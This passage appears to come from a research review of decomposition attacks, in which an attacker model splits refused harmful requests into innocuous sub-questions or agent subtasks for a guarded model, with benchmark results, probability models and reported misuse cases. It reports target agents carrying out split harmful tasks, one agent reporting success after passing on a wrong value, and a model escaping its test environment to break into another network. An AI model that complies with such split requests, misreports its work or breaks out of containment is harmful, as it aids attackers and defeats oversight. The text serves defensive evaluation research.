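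General ability didn't fully predict which attackers would do well, either. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks without help from a target model. With help from GPT-5.5, Gemma completed three of its nine remaining eligible tasks and Qwen completed none. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, but Muse Glimmer also did much worse than the larger Gemma model on both benchmarks, despite being almost the same size.

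## Which step of the attack holds it back?

Retraining only the decomposer made several attacks clearly more successful, so poor sub-questions hold back at least some attacks. In other tests the sub-questions were good enough, and most failures came from the target's mistakes in answering them. Both findings can hold because the weakest step can differ between kinds of task.

### Four chances multiplied together

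Suppose an attack succeeds only if the plan covers the task, the target answers the sub-questions, the answers are right, and the composer combines them correctly. The chance of success is then

$$P = p_{\text{cover}} \times p_{\text{answer}} \times p_{\text{right}} \times p_{\text{combine}}$$

If the four steps have success chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the attack succeeds 24.3% of the time, although no single step fails more than half the time. The table shows how the attack's success rate changes when one chance improves and the other three stay the same.

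| Step | Chance now | Success after adding 0.1 to this step | Success if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan covers the task | 0.9 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| The target answers | 0.5 | 29.2% | 48.6% |
| The answers are right | 0.9 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| The composer combines them correctly | 0.6 | 28.4% | 40.5% |

Raising a step's chance of success by a given amount helps most at the weakest step, because the gain is multiplied by the chances of the other three steps, and that product is largest when the weakest step is the one left out. The last column is closer to what people usually mean by a limiting factor. In this example, perfect planning would add less than 3 points to the success rate, while a target that never refused would double it.

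The formula counts only attacks in which every step works, but a composer can also guess the right answer. On a question with four options, a composer that guesses whenever a step fails would be right 43% of the time (0.243 + 0.757 × 0.25). By the same arithmetic, a score of 50% on a test made up of such questions means that the attack worked only about a third of the time.

### Why better sub-questions also affect refusals and synthesis

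The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as each chance refers to cases where the earlier steps worked. But the table does assume independence, because it changes one step's chance and keeps the others fixed. Changing the decomposer usually also changes the chances for the target and the composer, since both depend on the sub-questions it writes.

Better planning could show up in the results as fewer refusals or as fewer mistakes in combining. In the film quiz, the assistant refuses to say which film won in the year Spielberg was born but will say which film won at the 1946 ceremony, so a player can avoid a refusal by asking for the same information the second way. A player who asks for a table of winners that lists only ceremony years avoids a mistake in combining, because there is no release-year column to look in by mistake.

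Suppose a better decomposer raises the chance of coverage from 0.9 to 0.95, the chance of an answer from 0.5 to 0.65 and the chance of correct synthesis from 0.6 to 0.7, while the rest of the attack still has a 0.9 chance of succeeding. Overall success rises from 24.3% to 38.9%, but better coverage alone would raise it only to 25.7%. A researcher who recorded where each attack failed would attribute most failures to refusals and synthesis, even though swapping the decomposers would show that planning mattered a lot. The claim that the attacker's skill limits attacks is about the effect of changing the decomposer, so a count of failures at each step can't refute it.

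Treating the target's response as a yes or no is also a simplification. Of the 24,000 replies Liao and colleagues collected, 3.2% were outright refusals, which leave the composer with almost nothing, and 7.2% were partial refusals, which still gave some relevant information. Two targets with the same overall refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in how much they hinder the attack.

### Retraining only the decomposer

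Brown and colleagues came closest to the swap. They also used their benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), to test detectors that judge a user's requests together. They selected its 50 biology questions so that weak models get them wrong, safety-trained models refuse them, and strong unguarded models agree on the answers.

Each filter removes one explanation for a successful attack. If the weak model can't answer the question alone, the attacker probably needs the target. If safety-trained models refuse the question, simply asking it won't work. If strong models agree on the answer, a capable target probably knows it, which keeps $p_{\text{right}}$ fairly high. Questions that passed every filter were hard to find. Brown and colleagues also tried difficult maths problems and standard jailbreak test requests, but none was both hard enough and reliably refused.

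The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers. The researchers then trained a second copy on sub-questions that OpenAI's o3-mini had written for harmless exam questions. The trained copy replaced the original as decomposer, and the original remained the composer. The table gives the percentage of questions the attack answered correctly.

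| Target | Untrained decomposer | Trained decomposer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 65.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 5.3 |

Because the composer and target were unchanged, the gains must have come from different sub-questions. Corrected for guessing, the rise on o3 would be about 36% to 58%. This result is the best evidence in the literature that decomposition skill limits attacks. It also shows that an attacker can acquire some of the skill without harmful training data, as one would expect from the studies of distillation on ordinary questions.

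The sample is only 50 questions, though, so the gain on o3 amounts to about eight questions and the gain on GPT-5 to fewer than three. A success rate measured on 50 questions has a standard error of up to 7 points, although using the same questions for both decomposers makes the differences between them more reliable than this suggests. The result is also more credible because training raised success on every target except o3-mini.

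In a control experiment, Brown and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the trained copy had become better at biology, or at working out answers and slipping them into its sub-questions, as the decomposer trained by Chen and colleagues did on maths problems. They had the untrained Qwen model answer the sub-questions itself. With 3, 6, 9 and 12 sub-questions, using the trained decomposer changed accuracy by +2.0, +2.0, −0.8 and −0.4 points. All the scores were between 27% and 34%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

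So the better sub-questions helped only when a strong model answered them. The four-step model predicts that planning skill matters more when the target knows more. If $p_{\text{right}}$ in the earlier example were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the better decomposer would raise success from 2.7% to 4.3%, a gain of less than 2 points instead of almost 15.

It's less clear how the training helped. The new sub-questions may have covered the tasks better, or the targets may have refused fewer of them. The exception, o3-mini, weakly supports the second explanation. It routinely answered the original questions when the researchers asked them directly, so it probably also answered clumsy sub-questions, and more innocuous ones would have helped the attacker little. But o3-mini was also one of the less capable targets, which could have limited the benefit for a different reason. Measuring how often the targets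 answered each set of sub-questions would help to settle this.

### How many answers does the composer need?

Refusals clearly hindered attackers in BSD, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the sub-questions. At GPT-5's rate of 48.3%, an attack that needed six independent answers would get them all about 1% of the time. The attacks on GPT-5 did much better than the attacker model alone, so the composer must often have succeeded with some answers missing. Refusals may also have clustered, so that some questions got nearly all their sub-answers and others got very few.

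When a larger attacker model, Mixtral 8x22B, targeted GPT-4.1, accuracy rose steadily with the number of sub-questions. It didn't rise when Mixtral answered the sub-questions itself, so the improvement came from GPT-4.1's replies. At GPT-5's compliance rate of about one half, asking twelve sub-questions instead of six would raise the average number of answers from about three to about six.

This weakens the case that skill is the limiting factor. An attacker who can't write six good questions may do nearly as well with twelve mediocre ones, which takes persistence more than planning. Asking more questions works best when the sub-answers are pieces of evidence and several of them support the same conclusion. If a result depends on one fact that the attacker doesn't think to ask about, more questions on other points won't supply it.

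One test suggests that refusals mattered little for a more compliant target. The researchers made an easier set of 126 biology questions and used it to attack Llama 3.1 8B, succeeding 84% of the time. When they also obtained replies to the sub-questions the model had refused, success rose only to 87%. However, Llama 3.1 8B is a much weaker target than GPT-5, and an 84% success rate leaves little room for improvement.

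Compliance also depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the sub-questions in Liao and colleagues' experiment with no sign of refusal, while GPT-5 answered 48.3% in BSD. The models are closely related, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions. For BSD, Brown and colleagues chose questions that models refuse, and the sub-questions would have inherited some of that sensitivity. Liao and colleagues used harmful goals from many areas and neutrally worded sub-questions.

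The scoring can also hide a weak step. As a secondary measure, Liao and colleagues had language models rate how specific and convincing each final answer was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.85 with the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) as target to 0.98 with GPT-5.2, and each judge gave the maximum score to at least two-thirds of the answers. A fluent answer that leaves out an essential fact can still look specific and convincing, so these ratings don't establish that hardly anything holds the attack back. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer is stricter, although it allows guessing.

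### The cost of splitting a question

Splitting a question can lower accuracy. Brown and colleagues repeated their attack on WMDP, the public dataset that Glukhov and colleagues had used. Strong models almost never refuse WMDP questions, and asking the questions directly gave higher accuracy than the decomposition attack did. Since there were few refusals to avoid, the loss must come mostly from poor coverage and faulty synthesis. The comparison also shows that the gains on BSD didn't come simply from having the models do more work on each question.

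An ordinary jailbreak gets the target to answer the whole question, so nobody has to plan sub-questions or combine replies. In the example with chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the three steps other than the accuracy of the answers have a combined chance of 27%. A jailbreak that worked more than 27% of the time, without making the answers worse, would beat the decomposition attack.

Brown and colleagues compared their attack with four jailbreak methods, allowing each method 12 calls to the target. The attack with the trained decomposer did best on some targets, including o3 and GPT-4o, but jailbreaks did better on others. Where a jailbreak does better, the attacker's skill at splitting questions doesn't limit misuse of that target, because the attacker can use the jailbreak, which is simpler.

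Avoiding the vague or wrong answers that jailbroken models often give is becoming a weaker reason to use decomposition. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), more capable models lost no more accuracy than weaker ones under almost every jailbreak tested. Decomposition's remaining advantage is that its requests are harder for a filter to catch because they look more ordinary.

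How much decomposition helped the attacker also varied by subject, and it helped less on BSD's cybersecurity questions than on its biology questions.

### When the target carries out the steps

DecompBench, Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark of 253 agent tasks, tests actions instead of answers. GPT-4o split each task into six subtasks on average. The researchers cleared the conversation after every subtask, so an agent knew about earlier steps only from the changes those steps had made to its environment.

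Each task had about four checkpoints and counted as a success only if it passed all of them. Automatic rules covered three-quarters of the checkpoints, such as whether a certain record existed at the end. GPT-4o judged the rest, and on a sample of 150 it agreed with a human 91% of the time. This method is stricter than asking a model whether an answer looks useful.

The table gives percentages. The refusal column shows how often an agent refused at least one subtask, and the last column shows the share of failed tasks in which the agent made a mistake without refusing any subtask.

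| Agent | Success, whole task | Success, split task | Refusals, split task | Failures from execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 68.3 | 5.7 | 82.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 6.2 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 9.1 | 74.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 48.2 | 16.6 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 14.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7 | 32.0 | 1.8 | 97.2 |

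Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, and completed at most 2.8%. Once the tasks were split up, these six completed between 42.7% and 68.3%. Execution errors accounted for 67.9% to 97.2% of the remaining failures across all seven agents.

No refused task counted as a success, so the table also shows how much each kind of failure lowered the success rate. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the tasks, refused part of 14.6%, and made mistakes in the remaining 42.7%. Removing its refusals could have raised its success rate to 57.3% at most, while removing its mistakes would have raised it to 85.4%. Refusals also don't explain why the strongest agents did worse than the small ones. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had completed every task it refused, its success rate would have been 64.8%, still below GPT-5-mini's.

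Qwen3-Coder-30B is informative because it attempted most of the whole tasks. It completed about 21% of those it didn't refuse, and that rate rose to 33% after the tasks were split. So splitting made the work easier as well as less suspicious, the opposite of what happened with the WMDP questions. Smaller instructions seem to help with long jobs that involve many actions, as least-to-most prompting did with hard problems, but a model that already knows a fact gains nothing from answering related questions.

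### Can a bad plan cause an execution error?

Kothamasu and colleagues sorted the execution errors into eight causes, none of which accounted for more than 30% of any agent's errors. For four of the seven agents, the most common cause was misusing software. In one case that better planning probably wouldn't have prevented, an agent understood what it had to write to a database but kept mistyping a column name or giving a value in the wrong format until it ran out of steps.

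Other failures are harder to attribute to either the agent or the decomposer. Some agents couldn't find the table or channel they needed, did something related to the instruction instead of following it, or misread a value from an earlier subtask. In one run, an agent misread a reply and passed on the wrong value, which ruined every later step, yet the agent reported success throughout. A careless agent could make any of these mistakes, but a vague subtask could also cause them, especially when the agent has no memory of the conversation and the decomposer has left out context. A better plan might also have included a step to check the value before using it.

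In 198 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, the first error came in the last third of the subtasks 57% of the time, in the middle third 15% and in the first third 28%. If every subtask had been equally likely to fail, first errors would have been slightly more common early in the sequence, because a run can only make its first error late if it has got everything before that right. The final subtasks must therefore have been harder. They often depend on the results of earlier ones, so the agent does some of the composer's work in solving them.

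The number of subtasks had no consistent effect on success, unlike the number of sub-questions in BSD. The groups contained different tasks, and the shortest and longest plans occurred only once each, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. A plausible reason for the difference is that an extra sub-question gives the composer another piece of evidence and does little damage if the target refuses it, whereas an extra action adds another step that can fail. An agent that must complete six steps, and independently succeeds at each 94% of the time, completes about 69% of its tasks, close to the best result in DecompBench. At 87% per step, it completes 43%, close to the result for Claude Opus 5.

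GPT-4o wrote every plan, so these results don't directly measure the value of planning. They show that its plans were usually good enough for a capable agent to finish the task, but not how far success would fall with a 7-billion-parameter decomposer or rise with one better than GPT-4o. The same limit applies to the experiment in which Jones and colleagues had models add security flaws to programs, because a human had set the plan in advance.

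### Do tasks built to be decomposable make planning look easy?

DecompBench probably makes planning look easier than it would be for an arbitrary harmful goal. Kothamasu and colleagues started with 335 individually neutral actions and wrote 101 outlines by hand, each showing the steps of a task and which steps depended on others. Software filled in the outlines with suitable actions, and GPT-4o turned the result into a request that stated only the goal. The decomposer saw the request and a description of the software, but not the outline. It still had to work out the steps and find wording that the agents would accept. But every task had a workable sequence of small actions, which isn't guaranteed outside the benchmark.

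The researchers chose this design for DecompBench because, they argue, tasks from older benchmarks may have no clean split, so a failed attack on one could reflect the task rather than the target's safety. That's a good reason if the aim is to test targets, but the design is a disadvantage for measuring planners, because part of a planner's job is to find out whether a task can be split at all.

Three of the agents were also tested on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 tasks adapted from single requests in earlier collections. Splitting the tasks raised the success rate from about 30–33% to 45–51%, a much smaller rise than for most agents on DecompBench. The table compares the results after splitting, in per cent.

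| Agent | Success, MT-AgentRisk | Success, DecompBench | Refusals, MT-AgentRisk | Refusals, DecompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48.5 | 68.3 | 24.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.7 | 68.1 | 19.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.7 | 32.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 |

The MT-AgentRisk tasks seem easier to carry out than those in DecompBench, since Qwen, which refused little in either benchmark, did much better on them. Yet GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku did about 20 points worse. All three agents refused three to four times as often as in DecompBench, as one would expect if some of the tasks didn't divide into harmless-looking parts. Splitting raised success less than in DecompBench, but this is harder to interpret because the agents had refused fewer of the whole tasks and so had less to gain. Differences in how the two sets of tasks were split could also explain part of the gap.

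BSD helps the planner in a different way, because its questions are multiple-choice and the decomposer sees the options. If the film quiz offered *Casablanca*, *The Lost Weekend*, *Gentleman's Agreement* and *Hamlet* as possible answers, a player could ask when each film won and when Spielberg was born, without thinking of a better plan. A person with an open-ended goal has no such list. BSD also selects questions that models refuse, which makes its sub-questions unusually hard to get answered. The benchmark may therefore overstate the importance of refusals and understate how hard it is to cover a task with sub-questions.

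The gain from retraining in BSD is better evidence of which step limits the attack than the high success rates in DecompBench. Before retraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote sub-questions that failed to draw out much of what o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could contribute, even though it had the answer options as a guide. Open-ended expert tasks might leave more room for improvement, or they might be impossible to split into innocuous sub-questions, even for a better planner.

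## What do stronger open-weight models change?

Stronger open-weight models make attackers more successful but less reliant on the guarded target model. An attacker whose own model can answer a forbidden question doesn't need to split it up for the target. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so decomposition mainly matters for tasks that closed models couldn't do until recently.

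### Success can rise while uplift falls

Suppose an attacker model completes a share $w$ of a set of tasks alone. With the target's help, it also completes a share $g$ of the tasks it would otherwise fail. But splitting a task can spoil it, so the attacker loses a share $l$ of the tasks it could have done alone. The uplift is then

$$\Delta = (1-w)g - wl$$

As the attacker improves, $w$ rises because it solves more tasks without the target. Using the target can then correct fewer failures and has more chances to turn a success into a failure. Uplift therefore falls unless the attacker also gets much better at using the target.

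Suppose a weak attacker completes 30% of the tasks alone and, with the target's help, 30% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. A strong attacker completes 70% alone and, with the same help, 50% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Using the target also makes each attacker fail 5% of the tasks it could have done alone. Overall, the weak attacker succeeds 49.5% of the time with the target, an uplift of 19.5 points. The strong attacker succeeds 81.5% of the time, but its uplift is only 11.5 points, even though it makes better use of the target.

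A fall in uplift means that a developer's own model adds less to what attackers can already do, which is useful to know when deciding how strict to make that model. The success rate is the better measure of how much harm attackers can do, so a fall in uplift isn't reassuring by itself. Skill at planning and combining is reflected mainly in $g$, which neither uplift nor the success rate gives directly.

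### Near-frontier attackers on BSD

Brown and colleagues ran most of their attacks with a 7-billion-parameter attacker model, but they also tried four much larger open-weight models on BSD's 50 biology questions. Each model split every question into six sub-questions and combined the replies. The researchers didn't train the larger models to decompose questions and spent less time tuning the attack than they had with the small model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with uplift in percentage points.

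| Attacker model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 10 | 88 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 85 | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 26 | 83 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34 | 71 | 37 | 81 | 47 |

Each uplift has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points, so the difference between the two Qwen models with GPT-5 could be due to chance.

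On its own, the small attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than guessing. It reached 45% success with GPT-5, or 51% with a trained decomposer. All four large models beat that by at least 20 points without training, but the two large Qwen models gained less from GPT-5 than the small one did.

The attacker's strength mattered much less against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the small model reached 79%, only 2 to 9 points below the large ones. This is likely because GPT-5 refused about half of the small model's sub-questions, leaving gaps that only a knowledgeable attacker could fill, while Gemini was far more willing to discuss these topics, so even a 7-billion-parameter model could get most of what it needed. If so, the large models did better against GPT-5 partly because they knew more biology, not only because they asked better questions.

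Estimates of $g$ point the same way. If splitting questions turned no correct answers into wrong ones and the small model started at 25%, GPT-5 rescued about 27% of the small model's failures and about 31% of Qwen2.5-72B's. Gemini rescued about 72% and 63%, respectively. By this measure, a model ten times the size was hardly better at using the target's help. The measure probably understates the larger model's ability, because the questions that a 72-billion-parameter model gets wrong are harder than those that only a small model gets wrong.

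Qwen3-235B's zero could also mean either that GPT-5's replies contained nothing useful to it, or that they helped it answer some questions correctly while the splitting made it get as many others wrong. The second is quite possible, since splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the target would have answered directly.

### Refusals by the attacker model

The largest uplifts in the table are the least reliable. Brown and colleagues note that Kimi K2 and Llama-3.1-405B scored lower on their own because they refused some of the questions. A refusal scores zero, which is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. If Llama had refused half of the questions and matched Qwen2.5-72B's 68% on the rest, it would have got 34%, which is its actual score.

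Much of Llama's 37-point uplift may therefore come from bypassing Llama's own safety training. A serious attacker wouldn't need GPT-5 for that because, according to the same paper, modest further training removes the safety training from an open-weight model. If a version of Llama that never refused scored 68% alone and still reached 71% with GPT-5, its uplift would be 3 points. Removing the refusals might also improve its score with GPT-5, so the uplift could be larger, but it's unlikely to be 37 points.

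Having Llama answer its own sub-questions would have helped separate the effect of splitting the question from the effect of using GPT-5. Any gain over Llama's direct score would then have come from splitting the question, and only the remaining gain from GPT-5.

### How the choice of questions affects uplift

Brown and colleagues applied BSD's difficulty filter in a way that makes small and large attackers hard to compare. They kept questions that their weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, answered wrongly in at least four of five runs. A model that guesses on a four-option question has a 63% chance of failing that often, so some questions probably passed the filter by chance. More importantly, the filter removed nearly every question that Qwen2.5-7B could answer alone, which gave it a low baseline and plenty of room for uplift.

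The filter had no comparable effect on the four large models, which could already answer many of the questions. Russinovich and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each attacker model only on tasks it had failed alone. Doing the same for Qwen3-235B would leave only about 13 of BSD's 50 questions. Its uplift on those 13 would better indicate what GPT-5 can add, though 13 questions are too few to measure the uplift well.

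The answer key causes a different problem, because it came from models rather than experts. The researchers kept questions on which DeepSeek-V3, a Qwen3 model and GPT-4.1 agreed, and treated the shared answer as correct. If that Qwen3 model was Qwen3-235B or a close relative, the key favours Qwen3-235B's own answers, which raises its score when it works alone and leaves less room for uplift. Where all three models made the same mistake, a GPT-5 reply that corrected it would count against the attack.

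Errors in the answer key may also be more common in BSD than in the pool it came from. The last filter, a difficulty test, cut 1,227 questions to about 50. When the key is wrong, a weak model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes as difficult. If 1% of the 1,227 questions had a wrong key and all of them passed, they would make up almost a quarter of the final set.

Probably less than a quarter of the answer key is wrong, because the best attacks scored almost 89%, which would be hard to do otherwise. Across ten models, BSD scores also closely tracked performance on harder biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Still, a 10-point uplift on this benchmark is only five questions, so a few bad ones could noticeably change it. The results show that near-frontier attackers succeed more often than small ones, but they don't establish that a model like Qwen3-235B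 gains nothing from GPT-5.

### What a guarded model could add at parity

Uplift could survive even if open-weight models caught up completely. Brown and colleagues suggest three ways in which this could happen.

The two models may have complementary strengths. An open-weight model might know more, for example, while a guarded one reasons more consistently over a long task. If each model can do 70% of a set of tasks and their failures are independent, together they can do 91%. To benefit, the attacker has to recognise which model is right when they disagree, or know in advance which parts to give to each. In the film quiz, a player who knows directors well and the Oscars badly should ask only about the Oscars. A decomposer would likewise need to know its own weaknesses, which is a slightly different skill from covering the task.

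A second possible reason to use a guarded model is its faster servers, because models that reason at length do better when they can explore more options. Cheap computation is a weaker reason. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

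Finally, the company may connect its model to tools or private data that the attacker can't get elsewhere. Here too, a stronger open-weight model makes little difference, because the target's advantage comes from those tools or data.

The paper also defends testing with weak attacker models on the grounds that they can stand in for people without expertise. By that reasoning, the results for Qwen2.5-7B remain useful however good open-weight models become. But a novice can also download a strong open-weight model, so a novice using one is probably a better baseline than a novice alone.

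### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. The usual method is to find the closed model that an open-weight model matches and count the time between their releases.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives three months for October 2025, so the overall gap hadn't been closing. The gap was larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier.

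The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar figures in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared that model's overall ability to GPT-5.2's. The latest estimate is from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

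| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
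| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published model scores | 93 days |

Public tests may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although the two were about level in cybersecurity.

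A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. It warned that its estimate wasn't a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

If open-weight models stay about half a year behind guarded ones, decomposition is useful for any particular task for only about that long. That period starts when a guarded model can first help much with the task and ends when an open-weight model can do it alone. The uplift on a fixed set of questions such as BSD should therefore shrink towards zero as open-weight models improve. Guarded models can still contribute to misuse, because each new generation brings harder tasks within reach. A benchmark would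 need new questions every few months to measure that contribution.

Under the capability-gap rule, jailbreaks will fail as target models become more capable than their attackers. This forecast assumes that the attacker's ability is fixed, but an attacker who keeps switching to the latest open-weight model stays a few months behind the target.

### What the lag means for planning and synthesis

Today's best open-weight models can probably plan how to split short expert questions and combine the replies well enough. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in CAISI's tests, compared with 95.5% for GPT-5.5 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. A model that can answer such questions alone should have little trouble splitting them up or reading the replies. Training has already brought much smaller models close to large ones at splitting ordinary questions.

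An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately probably has enough planning ability for tasks like those in DecompBench. GPT-4o's plans were good enough for some agents to complete 68% of those tasks, and CAISI rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than GPT-4o. General benchmarks don't test whether a model can find sub-questions that the target will accept, so that could still be a problem.

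Open-weight models are much weaker than closed models on long tasks. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. AISI also found that open-weight models lag further behind on its simulated attacks, which involve dozens of dependent steps, than on its short cybersecurity tasks.

The newer Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most cyber-capable US models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole sequence in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. In later tests by Irregular,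 a security research firm, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), that was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

AISI warns against concluding from its results that planning limits open-weight attackers on long tasks. A model may stall because it can't keep to a long plan or because it lacks the technical skill for one particular step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, which fits either explanation. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it also treats the larger lag on long attacks as weaker evidence.

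Decomposition should help more when one difficult step stops the attacker's model than when the model loses track of the plan. The attacker can try to get help with a single step from a guarded target, and even a short exchange could be enough. If the model has lost track of the plan, answers to separate sub-questions won't help much, because it still has to decide what to do next. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by giving a stalled model the solution to its current step and measuring how much further it gets.

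### Misuse without a guarded target

In cybersecurity, open-weight models can increasingly do the whole task alone. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could autonomously build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, without help from a guarded model.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this with Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI also saw weak safeguards in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused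 most requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did.

These refusal rates matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones. An attacker who runs a model privately can train the refusals away, and no company can monitor the conversations or close the account. Even a closed model that refused every suspicious sub-question couldn't prevent this misuse of open-weight models.

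A guarded model can also help attackers before an attack begins. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) showed that training open-weight models on a guarded model's harmless answers transferred some of that model's capability to them.

### Who supplies the plan in real attacks?

In reported cases, people have usually chosen the goal and the overall approach, while models have taken over more and more of the intermediate planning. The reports can't show whether planning was the limiting factor, because they don't show how the attacks would have gone with a better or worse plan. They also cover only attacks that someone detected.

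In the earliest cases, people split harmful requests themselves. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several separate factual questions instead of asking how to build a bomb. They treat this as decomposition, but he may have just asked about what he didn't know, without trying to disguise anything. It can be hard to tell a decomposition attack from ordinary research by someone with bad intentions.

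In another example, people used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. The models helped with each stage of hiring, including cover letters and interview answers. Splitting up the task took hardly any skill, because employers already divide hiring into these stages. When anyone can look up the steps to a harmful goal, an attacker's skill at decomposition can't be what limits success.

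Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign describes a different division of labour. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, the attackers split multi-stage intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible in isolation, and kept track of context across sessions. Anthropic says people chose the targets, built the software that ran the campaign and approved the most important steps. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, including working out many of the smaller steps. The attackers also deceived Claude about the work's purpose, so splitting requests wasn't their only way past its refusals.

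The humans in that campaign planned the overall operation and left much of the detailed planning to the guarded target model. Attackers in most experiments don't share planning with the target. Sharing it reduces the skill an attacker needs but risks revealing the goal. Anthropic eventually identified and banned the accounts involved.

Later reports suggest that people's share of the work has shrunk further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes people as stepping in only at critical decision points. It mentions suspected Chinese attackers who reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The consultancy sells cyber defence and gives this account secondhand, so it's weak evidence about how people and tools divided the planning.

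In its other example, from July, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's network. No human attacker was involved and no one had given the model a plan, so the incident shows that a frontier model can plan an intrusion alone. It doesn't show that criminals can get a guarded model to do the same for them. Existing skill was important in the logs that Cisco Talos examined, which suggests that many criminals can't.

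Stronger open-weight models could reduce the need for decomposition skill more than stronger guarded models could, because a criminal doesn't have to hide the goal from an open-weight model. An open-weight model with its refusals removed can read the whole goal, write the plan and pick out the few steps it can't do itself. The criminal would then need a guarded model only for those steps. The espionage campaign didn't test this arrangement, because the guarded model did much of the planning.

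## How can defenders test for and detect attacks by better planners?

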